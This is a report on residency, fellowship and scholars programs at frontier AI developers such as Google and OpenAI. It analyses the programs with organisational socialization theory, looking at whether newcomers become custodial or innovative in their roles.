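# Residencies, fellowships and cohort onboarding at frontier AI developers

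## Cohort programs and the six dimensions of newcomer entry

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They bring in researchers in two broad ways. A company can interview one person for one post and settle the role, team and pay individually, or it can announce a program, invite applications from anyone who meets the conditions, and take in a group on the same terms for a set period. Google opened a year-long research residency of this second kind in 2015. OpenAI and Anthropic later built their own programs, some of them devoted to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

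Organisational researchers use the term socialization for the process by which a newcomer learns which attitudes, habits and ways of working an organisation accepts. Epstein (1983), in *Socialization practices and their consequences*, writes that it starts at the first contact, often a recruiting interview, and ends some time after the person begins work. A long-standing idea in this field is that how people join an organisation affects what they do later, in particular whether they take the job as they find it or try to change it. This matters for safety researchers because their job may include telling their employer that its plans are unsafe.

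### The routes into a developer

A cohort program brings a group of people into a developer on common terms. The members need not start on the same day, so a program that admits someone every month under one set of rules qualifies. Unrelated recruits who only share an induction morning are not in a cohort program. Residencies, safety fellowships and most internships are cohort programs.

A residency usually lasts six or twelve months. Residents work inside the developer's research teams, normally as salaried employees. The name comes from medicine, where new doctors train by working in a hospital.

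A safety fellowship pays people to research AI safety under a developer's mentors. The developer funds the work but often does not employ the fellow, who may live on a stipend or hold a contract with an outside organisation that handles payroll. A fellow who is not an employee may have less access to the company's internal models and code, and has to gain entry a second time to get a job there.

Interns are usually students whom the developer employs and pays for a few months, often over a summer. They then return to university, so a permanent job, if one follows, tends to come after a gap. An individually negotiated hire, by contrast, is an employee from the first day, normally with no end date. The developer pays a salary, commonly with shares on top, in amounts agreed case by case.

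Job titles are a poor guide to these categories. A "fellow" can be a salaried employee at one company and an outside researcher on a stipend at another, so classification has to rely on the terms of the contract. Conversion here means only a participant's move from a program into a permanent job at the same developer. Offers of such jobs are counted separately because some people turn them down.

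### Six dimensions, on a hospital ward

The usual vocabulary for comparing forms of entry comes from *Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977), a working paper by two researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management that was published as a book chapter in 1979. Van Maanen and Schein use the term "socialization tactics" for the ways an organisation structures newcomers' early experience, and they describe these tactics on six dimensions, each with two poles. A hospital that takes on nurses can illustrate all six.

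Two of the dimensions concern the setting. In collective entry, newcomers go through the same experiences as a group, as when twelve graduate nurses start together in September. In individual entry, each newcomer is brought in separately, like a nurse who joins a ward in March to replace a colleague. Newcomers in formal entry learn apart from the regular staff, perhaps for six weeks in a training room. In informal entry, a nurse works on the ward from the first shift and learns by doing the job.

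Two more dimensions concern what newcomers know about the stages of entry and their timing. Under sequential entry, the nurse passes through known stages. She watches, then gives medicines under supervision, then looks after her own patients. Under random entry, nobody has laid out the stages, or their order changes with the ward's needs that week. Under fixed entry, she knows that she will have her own patients after twelve weeks. Under variable entry, she gets them when the ward manager thinks she is ready, and she cannot tell when that will be.

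The remaining two dimensions concern the people already there. In serial entry, someone who has done the same job shows the newcomer how to do it, whereas in disjunctive entry there is no predecessor to copy, for instance because the hospital has just created the post. Investiture confirms the identity the newcomer brings, as when the ward staff ask how she worked at her last hospital and let her keep working that way. Divestiture removes part of that identity, as when she hears that her old habits are wrong and her colleagues accept her only once she has dropped them.

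Epstein uses a seventh dimension, tournament versus contest. In a tournament, one early failure shuts a person out of later promotion, while in a contest everyone keeps the same chance at each round. The 1979 chapter and the later work that builds on it include only the other six dimensions, but the seventh is relevant to any program that admits many people and keeps few.

Some definitions differ between authors. QIC-WD (2020), a US centre that studies the child-welfare workforce, defines the serial pole by how much existing workers help and mentor newcomers. Epstein's stricter definition requires role models who already hold the newcomer's intended role and groom their successors. At the computer firm where Epstein tested the theory, some new engineers had an official mentor, yet she judged the firm's practice to be disjunctive. Under QIC-WD's definition, those engineers' entry was at least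 partly serial. Nearly all research programs include mentoring, which places them at the serial pole under QIC-WD's definition but may not be enough under Epstein's.

### What each tactic should produce

Van Maanen and Schein were interested in how newcomers come to treat their jobs. A person with a custodial role orientation accepts the job, its methods and its aims as found. One with an innovative role orientation is ready to change how the job is done or what it is for. For example, a nurse might change the method by redesigning the form for handing patients over to the night shift, or question the purpose by arguing that half the patients should never have been admitted. Neither orientation is inherently better, since a hospital also needs staff who follow established methods.

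Epstein instead sorts responses as innovative or non-innovative, and her second category is wider than "custodial". She uses three outcomes from earlier work by Schein: conformity, in which the newcomer accepts all of an organisation's norms; rebellion, in which the newcomer rejects them all; and creative individualism, in which the newcomer accepts only the norms the organisation cannot do without. She counts both conformists and rebels as non-innovative, the rebels because fighting the system leaves them no energy to improve it. But rebels are not custodial, because they do not accept the organisation's aims as given, as when someone leaves a developer in protest.

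Epstein explains why tactics matter in terms of anxiety. Newcomers with very little anxiety follow the clear path in front of them, while those with a great deal conform because that is the quickest relief. Moderate anxiety, combined with reasonable security, leaves room to take risks. This part is Epstein's own proposal, adapted from research by Pelz and Andrews on "creative tension" among scientists and engineers. She adds that the right amount differs from person to person.

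Most of the predictions she draws from Van Maanen and Schein follow this reasoning. Formal entry spells out what newcomers may and may not do, so it should produce custodians. Collective entry should too, because a group settles on a shared view of its situation, which constrains each member. Epstein notes that a group set apart from the regular staff may also develop solidarity and resist the organisation, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Known stages and established role models leave newcomers little to work out, so they should also produce custodians. Random and disjunctive entry lack those constraints and should favour innovation.

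On this theory, a newcomer's orientation cannot be predicted from individual and informal entry without knowing the team. A newcomer who learns alone depends heavily on whoever happens to be nearby, and should become like those people, whether they are innovators or set in their ways.

### Where Jones disagrees

In 1986, the management scholar Gareth Jones regrouped the six dimensions into two sets. He called collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and investiture tactics institutionalized, meaning that entry is structured and shared, and he called their opposites individualized. He predicted that institutionalized tactics would lead to a custodial orientation and individualized tactics to an innovative one. He reasoned that newcomers tend to accept the ready answers that structure and support give them, while those without ready answers have to define the job for themselves.

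| Tactic | Van Maanen and Schein, as Epstein reads them | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | Custodial | Custodial |
| Individual | Depends on the people who train the newcomer | Innovative |
| Formal | Custodial | Custodial |
| Informal | Depends on the people who train the newcomer | Innovative |
| Sequential | Custodial | Custodial |
| Random | Innovative | Innovative |
| Fixed | Innovative | Custodial |
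| Variable | Custodial | Innovative |
| Serial | Custodial | Custodial |
| Disjunctive | Innovative | Innovative |
| Investiture | Innovative | Custodial |
| Divestiture | Custodial | Innovative |

The two accounts reach opposite conclusions about timetables. In the older one, if nobody knows when the next step will come, the people who can promote a newcomer or hold her back have a great deal of influence over her, and she conforms to please them. A published timetable takes that influence away. Jones argues that a timetable adds to a newcomer's certainty, which leads to acceptance.

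Epstein's version of the older view is somewhat inconsistent. She writes that fixed entry most likely leads to innovation, but her summary table allows for either outcome. She also holds that a known timetable produces little anxiety and that little anxiety means conformity, which gives Jones's view some support. Her study of the computer firm, based on interviews with thirteen supervisors, contradicted the theory only on this dimension, because the firm had no fixed timetables but was known for innovation. This is weak evidence for Jones, since Epstein relied on an internal document and an outside observer's account for the firm's innovativeness and did not measure it in the newcomers.

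A research residency may last exactly six months and end with a decision on permanent employment. The managers who make that decision keep the power that Van Maanen and Schein thought a fixed calendar would remove, so a resident who knows the end date still has every reason to please them. It therefore seems too simple to credit such a program with the freedom they expected from fixed entry.

The dispute over investiture is about how newcomers respond to approval. In Epstein's account, an organisation that confirms newcomers' identities tolerates their oddities and listens to their ideas, so they feel free to innovate, while divestiture disrupts them, raises their anxiety and pushes them to conform. Jones stresses the support that newcomers get from established staff, and expects people who feel welcome to accept what their hosts show them. Both accounts are plausible, and they may describe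 different people. Recruitment also complicates the dispute, since Epstein's firm looked for individualistic and creative recruits but ended up with a rather uniform staff. An organisation that picks people who already fit can leave their identities alone, and any resulting likeness is then a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who entered rather than from anyone changing.

For a program that is collective, formal, sequential, fixed, serial and welcoming, Jones predicts custodians on all six dimensions. Van Maanen and Schein, on Epstein's reading, predict custodians on four and innovators on two, and their theory gives no weights for combining these predictions. Counting them would be a mistake anyway, because Epstein points out that organisations never practise one tactic in isolation and treats investiture as a kind of overview of the rest. The two theories make opposite predictions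 about a program that differs from ordinary hiring mainly in its fixed term and warm reception, so one of them would fit whether its graduates turned out loyal or troublesome.

### How to code a program

This report places each developer's program at one pole of each dimension, based on public documents such as application pages, announcements and published terms. If the documents do not show which pole applies, the program is coded "unknown" on that dimension. The codes describe a program's design, not its effects.

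The analysis is restricted to design because the evidence comes from company web pages. Epstein interviewed supervisors to learn what the organisation intended, and she was careful to call the results espoused practices. To establish actual practice, she wrote, one would have to compare the supervisors' views with those of the newcomers. Jones surveyed newcomers instead. His Socialization Tactics Scale, which QIC-WD describes as the most common measure in the field, is a 30-item questionnaire on which people rate statements such as "This organization puts all newcomers through the same set of learning experiences." A company's web page is closer to Epstein's interviews than to Jones's survey, since a company can promise weekly mentoring there even if the mentor turns out to be too busy to provide it.

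A program counts as collective in Van Maanen and Schein's sense only if its documents describe experiences that participants share, such as joint training or a common workspace. Shared terms of admission are not enough. A resident who joins a research team on the first morning has an informal entry, even if the application was competitive and included three rounds of tests. A program is sequential if its documents name stages in a known order, and fixed if they give its length. The code uses QIC-WD's looser definition of serial entry, so an assigned mentor from the experienced staff is enough.

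Investiture will often be coded "unknown". Nearly every company writes on its recruitment page that it values applicants' particular backgrounds, but this is weak evidence of how colleagues treat them in the third month. Better evidence would be a rule that lets participants choose their own research question, or one that requires them to drop their previous line of work. The six codes exclude the chance of a permanent job, so that a fixed-term program with an open hiring decision does not look more settled than it is.

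## Google's year-long research residency from 2015

In October 2015 Google announced a twelve-month residency in Google Brain, its deep learning research group. Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Dean and Phillips (2017) presented the residency in *Google Brain Residency Program* as a way to start a research career. Applicants could have anything from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, or equivalent experience, and did not need to have worked in machine learning.

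The first 27 residents arrived in June 2016. Google chose them from more than 2,200 applicants (Dean, 2017, *The Google Brain Team*), accepting about one in eighty. Google's posts about later classes contain no applicant numbers. In *Submit your application by Friday, January 13th 2017*, a call sent to a mailing list for women in machine learning, Dean (2017) wrote that Google looked above all for hard work, motivation and a strong interest in the field. Because Google accepted so few applicants and chose them partly for their enthusiasm, it is hard to credit the residency with their enthusiasm afterwards.

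Applications for the second class opened on 1 September 2016 and closed on 13 January 2017. Interviews began in February, Google promised answers by April, and the year started in early July. The class had 35 members according to Metz and Liu (2017), in *The Google Brain Residency Program*, though Dean wrote 36 a few months later.

Google then opened the program to research groups outside Brain and renamed it the Google AI Residency. The 2018 class was the first to join teams across Google's offices worldwide (Google Research, *Highlights from the Google AI Residency Program*, 2018). By November 2019 the program had nearly 100 residents at nine locations, according to *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019). Meckley, who managed the program, also announced that residents could extend their stay from twelve months to as long as eighteen, starting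 with the next cycle.

### From arrival to departure

Google Research's *Google AI Residency Program*, the page for applicants to the 2018 class, gives the fullest official description of the year. Residents spent their first two weeks alternating between Google's orientation sessions and introductory deep learning classes. Each then received a project to finish within a week while looking for longer projects and mentors.

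Residents could choose from a list of proposed projects or suggest a new one, and Google advised a mix of short and long projects. Mentors were then matched to residents based on these projects. A resident could have more than one mentor at a time, and the mentors changed as projects started and ended. Google waited a few weeks before making these matches so that residents could first meet researchers and hear about the researchers' interests.

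The rest of the year had no curriculum. Residents read papers, worked on research projects and tried to publish at leading conferences. Google compared this period to a master's or PhD program.

Raffel, a member of the first class who had just finished a PhD on machine learning for music, made the same comparison in a long account on his website. He found his days much like those of his PhD. He read papers for an hour or two each morning and spent the rest of the day writing code for experiments, with the usual rush before conference deadlines. Several people advised him informally, and he updated them on his progress and brought them ideas.

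Brain did differ from a university in two ways. Raffel could run an experiment on dozens or even hundreds of graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, whereas during his PhD he had worked hard to get the most out of one. Brain also had so many researchers that, for the first time, he had to turn down or postpone promising collaborations.

His projects suggest how much freedom a resident had. He first tried to find structure in sequences, such as the way characters form words and words form sentences. His model shortened a sequence by selecting, item by item, what to keep. It worked on a toy problem but on little else. On a standard speech-recognition test, it got about 30% of the speech sounds wrong, compared with about 17% for the best systems. He wrote it up as a short workshop paper anyway, to show others that the training method was possible.

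The second project grew out of the failure. Many models then used attention, a component that lets a model consult its whole input each time it produces a piece of output. This is slow for long inputs because the work grows with the square of the length, and the model cannot start producing output until the input has ended. Raffel used his item-by-item decisions to build a version that only moves forward through the input, so the work grows in proportion to the length and output can begin while input is still arriving. He tested it in four of Google's existing codebases and published it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Some fellow residents and other colleagues turned out to be building a very similar model, and he tried theirs on a text-summarizing task, where it failed to beat a simple baseline.

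A third paper began with a conversation between Raffel, another resident and an intern about an odd training method the intern had come across. Nobody seems to have assigned Raffel any of the three papers.

Google kept him on as a research scientist despite the early failure. In Epstein's terms, his year was closer to a contest than to a tournament. But he arrived with a doctorate and a research record, and a new graduate whose first project failed might have fared differently.

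Residents with less preparation also described having a lot of freedom. Metz and Liu quoted Melody Guan, who came from statistics, physics and chemistry and had never done serious programming. She enjoyed choosing her own topics, which ranged across vision, language and theory. On the 2018 program page, Sam Smith, a physicist in the second class, wrote that he had complete control over his research, and Ishaan Gulrajani, who had dropped out of college to found a startup, also praised the autonomy. Harini Kannan, who came straight from a master's degree at MIT, wrote more about the talks and reading groups. Google chose these statements for its own publicity, so they are weaker evidence than Raffel's account, although he had just accepted a job there when he wrote it.

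### Papers, PhDs and permanent jobs

Seven months into the first year, residents had submitted 21 papers to machine-learning conferences. Fourteen of these went to ICLR, a main conference in the field. In one of the ICLR papers, the resident Barret Zoph and the Brain researcher Quoc Le used one neural network to design others. By July 2017, Metz and Liu counted more than 30 published papers and 18 under review. Two months later, *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017) reported more than 40 accepted papers.

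These are high numbers for 27 people in a year, but they are weak evidence of what residents could do alone. Every paper in the list that Dean and Phillips published after seven months has at least one author who was not a resident. Some of those co-authors, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Samy Bengio, already had long records in the field. Without a comparison group of similar people who did not get in, nobody can tell how many of the papers the residents would have written elsewhere.

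At the end of the year many residents took permanent jobs in the group. Most of the others started PhDs at universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and Toronto, according to Google Research's *The Google Brain Team* (2018). Meckley's 2019 post adds that some went to non-profits and other companies. None of these posts gives a figure for how many residents took permanent jobs or declined offers, so the public record is no more precise than "many". Raffel had planned to take a university research post after the residency but decided to stay. He noted that Google was "on board" with this, so the decision was not his alone, but he did not describe how Google made it.

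The number of residents who left for PhDs is a reason not to see the residency purely as a recruiting channel. They could return later as researchers or bring Google's methods and software to a university, and a conversion rate would count neither outcome.

### How it ended, and what Google offers now

Google does not appear to have announced or explained the end of the residency. The last public call for applications that has come to light was in the original version of Google Research's November 2019 post about the third class, which invited applications for a fifth class starting in 2020. In June 2021 Google told Reuters that it still ran an 18-month program for AI researchers and had no updates on it (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *Google drops engineering residency after protests over 'inequities'*). An anonymous applicant on Glassdoor, an employer review website, described interviewing for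 the AI residency in June 2022 and waiting four months for a rejection.

In February 2023, *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Yeh, 2023) reviewed Google's work to train new researchers, including mentoring schemes, PhD fellowships and student researchers, but did not mention the residency. My best guess is that the program ended quietly in 2022 or soon after, but an anonymous review and an omission are thin evidence for a date.

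Google merged Brain with its London-based laboratory DeepMind in 2023. The combined organisation, Google DeepMind, now recruits newcomers to research through paid internships. Its *Student Researcher Program* offered placements of 12 to 24 weeks in the 2025–2026 cycle. Students had to work in person with a host team at a Google office at least four days a week. One application covers positions at Google DeepMind, Google Research and other Google teams.

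Student researchers in the new program must be enrolled in a degree, whereas the residency required students to graduate before they started. The new program would exclude Gulrajani, who had left college, and Kathryn Rough, who joined the residency's second class after finishing a doctorate in epidemiology. Internships are also an older and larger route than the residency. Brain hosted 46 interns in 2016 and over 100 in 2017, well above the number of residents in either year.

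### Facebook and Microsoft

Facebook, now Meta, had its own one-year AI residency by March 2019, when Meta Research published *Q&A with Facebook AI residents Tatiana Likhomanenko and Siddharth Karamcheti* (2019). The last class listed on Meta's page for applicants, *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program*, was due to start in fall 2023. The program aimed to prepare residents for graduate school. Meta paid them a salary without shares or an annual bonus and told them plainly that the program did not lead to a permanent job, although they could interview for one afterwards. This removed much of the pressure of a hiring decision at the end of a fixed term, but not all of it, because Meta could extend a residency by up to a year if it judged progress satisfactory.

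Microsoft started a one-year residency in September 2018 in Redmond, Washington, and Cambridge, England, and encouraged residents to apply for regular jobs at the end. Andi Peng, in an interview with Microsoft six weeks after she started, said that project teams pitched their work to residents for two weeks, and that residents and teams were then matched, with both sides having a choice. The Cambridge laboratory later merged this program with its postdoctoral posts. Microsoft's *Cambridge Residency* (2021) offers two-year positions that the company advertises one by one throughout the year, so recruitment now looks much more like ordinary hiring.

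### The engineers who objected to their pay

From 2014, Google also ran an Engineering Residency, which was unrelated to AI research. It gave new graduates a year of training and work on different teams, with a chance to earn a permanent job. Three former residents told Dastin and Dave that it gave them a cohort of peers to bond with.

In June 2020 residents gave Google's management a presentation and a letter. They described themselves as the company's most diverse pool of software engineers and objected that it paid them less than colleagues doing similar work. According to the presentation, residents received the lowest pay for their level, a smaller year-end bonus and no shares, which left them tens of thousands of dollars behind. Nearly all of them moved into regular jobs, but the low starting salary affected many of them for years. One source told Reuters that more than 500 current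 and former residents had signed the letter. Google replied that it worked to remove long-term disparities when it hired residents permanently.

A year later Google told alumni that it would replace the residency with Early Career Immersion, a program with mentoring and training in which participants would be permanent employees from the start. Google gave no reason for the change in the message, so it is unproven that the protest caused it. But the new terms removed the "probationary" feel of working without a guaranteed job, which had been criticized in the presentation.

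The engineers fit Epstein's caveat that collective entry can also lead to resistance. Google had put them all on the same terms, so they shared a grievance, and each could see that the low pay was a policy rather than personal bad luck. Someone who negotiates their pay individually may never learn that they are underpaid.

The case is limited evidence about role orientation. The letter concerned pay and fairness, and an engineer could sign it without wanting to change the work or its aims. Many signatories were also former residents who no longer depended on a conversion decision, and it is unknown how many signed while they still did.

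### Coding the research residency

The codes below follow the program as Google described it for the 2018 class.

| Dimension | Code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective | Common start, shared orientation and classes |
| Formal or informal | Informal | Research alongside regular staff after about three weeks |
| Sequential or random | Sequential | Classes, a one-week project, then longer projects with mentors |
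| Fixed or variable | Fixed | Twelve months |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Mentors from the research staff |
| Investiture or divestiture | Investiture | Residents could propose their own projects |

Some of the codes in the table were close calls. The opening weeks were formal, and the "informal" code is based on how short they were. The sequence also stopped early, since Google named no stages for the remaining eleven months. Google later loosened the program further by considering applicants for the 2020 class on a rolling basis, letting residents stay up to six months longer, and spreading them over nine sites, where a resident might see little of the rest of the class.

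The case for coding the residency as serial grew stronger with time, since the first class had no earlier residents to learn from. When the second class arrived, Raffel was a permanent researcher and looked forward to mentoring residents. He had held their position and now held the one many of them wanted, which comes close to Epstein's stricter definition of a role model.

Jones would predict that every coded feature of the residency except its informality tends to produce custodians. On Epstein's reading, Van Maanen and Schein would disagree with Jones about the fixed term and the investiture, and their prediction for informal entry would depend on what the surrounding researchers were like.

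Dean wrote in September 2017 that Brain's researchers set their own agendas, and Raffel found that nobody asked them to work on anything for a particular product. Choosing a problem was therefore already part of the job at Brain, so a resident's freedom to do it doesn't show that the resident was changing the job, although it would in many workplaces.

The timetable set admission, the first weeks and the leaving date, but residents chose what to study in between. Their choices were limited because they needed mentors willing to take up a project and results in time for the next conference deadline. A resident could do highly original work on neural networks and still accept the group's purpose without question. Questioning whether the group should publish its methods freely would be a clearer sign of an innovative role orientation. Raffel praised that openness, and none of the residents Google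 quoted challenged it, although Google was unlikely to include such a challenge on its recruitment page.

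## OpenAI's Scholars, Fellows and Residency, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI started two programs for newcomers to AI in 2018, Scholars and Fellows, and merged them into a six-month residency in 2022. OpenAI hoped its residents would stay, whereas many of Google's residents left for PhDs. People who ran or went through the programs have spoken publicly about who got permanent jobs, though their accounts seem at first to conflict.

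### Scholars and Fellows

OpenAI created the Scholars program for people from groups underrepresented in science and engineering (OpenAI, 2018). It paid each scholar in the first class $7,500 a month to study deep learning full-time from June to August 2018. Scholars could work remotely within US time zones. They needed to know some programming, calculus and linear algebra, but didn't need experience in machine learning. Each had a mentor, who met with them by video call for at least an hour a week. In return, scholars wrote a weekly blog post about what they were learning and finished an open-source project.

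OpenAI hoped to hire some of the Scholars, but its stated aim was to make the whole field more diverse. It received more than 700 applications for the eight places. The class included a former ballerina who had become a journalist, a Navajo painter and software developer who wanted to generate art, and Christine Payne, a classical pianist with a physics degree who used a soccer simulation to study how players communicate. The Scholars largely taught themselves. In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, Nadja Rhodes, a software engineer in the class who blogs as iconix (2018), described 13 weeks of intensive self-study with "a touch of guidance" from her mentor. At the end of the program, OpenAI reported that all eight had completed a project and gone on to work or teach in machine learning.

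One unusual criterion for choosing the first Scholars was applicants' explanation of why the money and mentoring would help them achieve something they couldn't otherwise. A program that picks people this way ought to make more difference to them than one that picks whoever is already strongest. But OpenAI (2018) left this criterion out of its call for the second class, and for the third class OpenAI (2019) required at least two years of software engineering.

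Scholars worked on individual projects but started as a group. OpenAI (2019) chose eight people from 550 applicants for the second class, which began with a welcome dinner in February 2019 and ended with a joint demo day in May. OpenAI promised each of them an interview for a permanent job. The last class had nine Scholars (OpenAI, 2021) and began in October 2020 with a virtual welcome event. By then OpenAI was paying $10,000 a month for six months.

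Christina Kim, one of the nine, is now a researcher at the company. She discussed the program in OpenAI's *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), a public talk with Brydon Eastman, a mathematician and former resident. She said the individual projects were somewhat isolating, but it helped to have eight other people struggling with the same things.

The Fellows program was closer to an apprenticeship. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) invited applications from people who wanted to become AI researchers but had no formal background in the field. Earlier recruits had come from genetics, physics, software engineering and theoretical computer science. Fellows spent two months working through a curriculum, learning about OpenAI's research and writing a project proposal, then four months carrying out the project with a mentor. OpenAI paid them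 about as much as interns at selective software companies in the San Francisco area and gave priority to applicants who could take a permanent job afterwards.

OpenAI also gave Fellows common start and end dates, which for the February 2019 class were 4 February and 2 August. Fellows were changing careers, whereas interns were finishing a degree, so Fellows could move straight into a job when the program ended. Hall (2018) reported in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that OpenAI was hiring "a number" of the six people in the first class. OpenAI then hired all six from the second (OpenAI, 2019).

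When OpenAI announced the Residency, it wrote that its mentorship programs had led to more than 20 permanent hires in three years, and that these hires made up one in six of its technical staff. That implies a technical staff of a little over 120. One of the hires was Payne, who had been a Scholar and then a Fellow. By the time of the announcement, she managed a research team under the name Christine McLeavey.

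The one-in-six figure measures how much OpenAI relied on the programs, not a participant's chance of getting a job. The four Scholars classes had 33 places and the first two Fellows classes had 12. Dividing 20 by those 45 places would be misleading, because OpenAI did not give the size of the later Fellows classes and some people went through both programs.

### Why OpenAI dropped the coursework

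The first residents started in April 2022. OpenAI said it was moving away from a curriculum so that newcomers could work with its teams on active projects. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wanted to teach the most important practical skills "in a hands-on way as quickly as possible." Kim believes another reason was that the Scholars' projects were isolated. The change was smaller for the Fellows because they had already spent four of their six months on research alongside OpenAI's teams.

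Some of the coursework moved to the period before admission. In the posting for the 2022 class, OpenAI gave preference to applicants who had started teaching themselves the fundamentals of machine learning. They could use *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, a part of the old Fellows curriculum that OpenAI had published as a free tutorial on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. Hart Andrin, a hedge-fund researcher who joined as a resident in 2023, recommended this sort of practice to new applicants at an August 2024 information session, which OpenAI (2025) later put online. The Fellows program had also asked for evidence of self-study, but then gave fellows two paid months to learn more.

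The merger also changed who could take part. The Scholars program had been remote and open only to underrepresented groups. Anyone could apply to the Residency, though OpenAI promised to make a special effort to hear from underrepresented groups. Residents were employees on a full salary and had to work in San Francisco. The first class had one track for software engineers and another for researchers from fields such as mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

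Outsiders can see less of the Residency than of the Scholars program. Scholars had to blog every week and publish their code, while residents work on research that OpenAI may keep secret. Most of the public information about the Residency comes from job postings and from talks that OpenAI hosted for potential applicants, where speakers had little reason to dwell on what went badly.

### From application to hiring decision

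At the 2024 session, Jackie Hehir, who managed the Residency, described it in some detail. She is a less reliable source on what came before it, because she recalled the Scholars as people pursuing PhDs or other higher degrees, which does not match OpenAI's calls for applicants.

Applicants needed no degree, but they had to be very good at programming and comfortable with advanced mathematics. OpenAI tested both over several weeks instead of using its usual technical interviews, which would have favored people who already knew machine learning. Hehir said the standard was equally high. OpenAI had taken on professional poker players, who turned out to be good at statistics. She advised people whose main research was already in AI to apply for a regular job instead.

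Other interviews were behavioral, and many of these returned to OpenAI's mission. The company describes it as making sure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence, its term for AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. Hehir suggested that applicants read about the mission beforehand. A resident who later speaks warmly of it may therefore have done so before being admitted.

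OpenAI then matched each successful applicant to a team. Kim said researchers who wanted a resident could look through applicants' portfolios and interview anyone who interested them. Hehir looked for teams whose work resembled what the applicant had done before, and some teams had no time for a newcomer. Applicants could learn only a limited amount about the teams' work, even after signing a nondisclosure agreement. Andrin spoke to a couple of teams but said he could not have chosen between them himself, because before joining he did not know what any of them did.

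OpenAI residents knew who their colleagues would be before they arrived, while Google residents spent a few weeks meeting researchers before Google assigned them mentors. OpenAI residents had to make a larger commitment with less information. Students could not stay enrolled, academics had to take formal leave, and Hehir asked applicants to consider whether they were ready to leave their old field.

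Residents worked closely with an assigned mentor for the first 60 to 90 days, between a third and a half of the program. They began with a starter project under the mentor's guidance, then moved on to a main project that was important to the team. Hehir compared the mentor to a coach who helps the resident avoid dead ends but does not hand out daily tasks. Eastman first received a long reading list from his manager.

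The team had often chosen the main project before the resident arrived, and might have been working on it for months. Some mentors left the choice more open. Andrin gave an example from his team's published work, though he had not worked on it himself. A language model writes many step-by-step solutions to a mathematics problem. A second model, trained to recognize whether a step is correct, rates the solutions, and the researchers keep the highest-rated one. A resident on such a project might collect the training data, train the second model, work out why the results were not as expected and design a better version.

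Eastman saw deadlines move forward without warning and promising projects become less important because someone elsewhere in the company had found a better approach. Residents gave one presentation halfway through the program, around when close mentoring ended, and another at the end. Eastman said that OpenAI cared less about whether residents finished a particular project than about the level they were working at by the end, and that it made the expected level very clear.

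### The mentor and the manager

Eastman had both a mentor and a manager, and only the manager decided whether he would get a permanent job. He thought this was useful because a resident could "look a little dumber" in front of the mentor, and could more easily ask the mentor for an honest opinion on how close the resident was to being hired.

This is a sensible answer to a problem with any trial period. Residents learn faster if they admit what they don't understand, but may keep quiet if the person listening will judge them. In Epstein's terms, the mentor adds some security to a situation that already causes plenty of anxiety. Eastman called the Residency a high-pressure environment and compared it to graduate school, "if grad school was supportive."

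The manager still has power over the resident under this division. A resident might admit to a mentor that a piece of code confuses them but hesitate to tell anyone that the project is a bad idea. It is also unclear how separate the two roles were in practice. Hehir described the mentor as the resident's advocate, and an advocate presumably talks to the person who decides. None of the speakers said whether managers asked mentors for their opinion.

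By 2024 many former residents had become mentors, and some were managers. Hehir valued having them in these roles because they remembered how anxious a resident can feel after a disappointing result. Kim, a former Scholar, had recently mentored a resident who got a permanent job. She had noticed how much it mattered that the resident kept colleagues informed about failures as well as successes.

Former residents who mentor newcomers come close to meeting Epstein's strict definition of a role model, as Raffel did at Google. But they are the residents OpenAI decided to keep. Newcomers can learn from them what the company rewards, but are less likely to hear from those who left.

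### From a shared start to rolling entry

OpenAI planned for everyone in the 2022 class to start on 18 April. For 2023, it offered a start date every quarter and reviewed applications as they came in. By March 2024, start dates depended on when a team had room. That year OpenAI also advertised a residency on a single team, Model Behavior, which looks even more like ordinary recruitment.

Hehir explained that the research teams' needs changed quickly, and that fixed start dates limited whom OpenAI could recruit and when teams could get help. New residents could now start in any month from January to October, usually within 60 to 100 days of the job posting. *Residency 2025*, posted in October 2024, and *Residency 2026* (2025) kept the flexible dates. OpenAI's careers page, *Emerging Talent*, still mentioned residencies in June 2026.

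Andrin said that some of the people who had joined with him were among his closest friends in the city, and he had recently travelled to New Zealand with fellow residents. After OpenAI switched to rolling entry, residents no longer reached each stage together, and one might be preparing a final presentation while another was in the first week. There were still 10 to 20 residents at any one time, and Hehir encouraged them to ask each other for advice. OpenAI made the change to suit its teams' hiring, not to influence anyone's attitudes, so comparing residents from before and after it could help show how starting together affects them.

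OpenAI still brings in some researchers as a cohort. In 2026 it was recruiting a small group of students and recent graduates as permanent research staff, who would begin with a month of joint training.

The numbers and pay below come from the postings, Hehir's session and the *Fortune* article *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025).

| Program | Start | Participants | Pay |
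|---|---|---|---|
| Scholars, 2018 | June | 8 | $7,500 a month for 3 months |
| Scholars, 2019 | February | 8 | $7,500 a month for 3 months |
| Scholars, spring 2020 | February | 8 places | $8,500 a month for 4 months |
| Scholars, 2020–2021 | October | 9 | $10,000 a month for 6 months |
| Fellows, 2018 | Shared start for each class | 6 in each of the first two classes | Similar to a selective software internship |
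| Residency, 2022 | 18 April | No public figure | Full salary, no public figure |
| Residency, 2023 | Quarterly | No public figure | $17,500 a month |
| Residency, 2024 | Flexible | A little over 30 expected | $210,000 a year |
| Residency, 2025 | Flexible | About 30 | $210,000 a year |
| Residency, 2026 | Flexible | No public figure | $18,300 a month plus shares |

The 2024 figures are consistent with each other. If about 30 people a year each stay for six months, there will be about 15 residents at any time, which is in the middle of Hehir's range.

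An annual salary of $210,000 equals $17,500 a month, so the rate did not change between 2023 and 2025. The increase for 2026 was under 5%, but OpenAI also advertised shares, which it had not mentioned in the 2023 posting. Google's engineering residents had complained about the lack of shares, among other things. OpenAI did not explain how many shares a resident who left after six months would keep.

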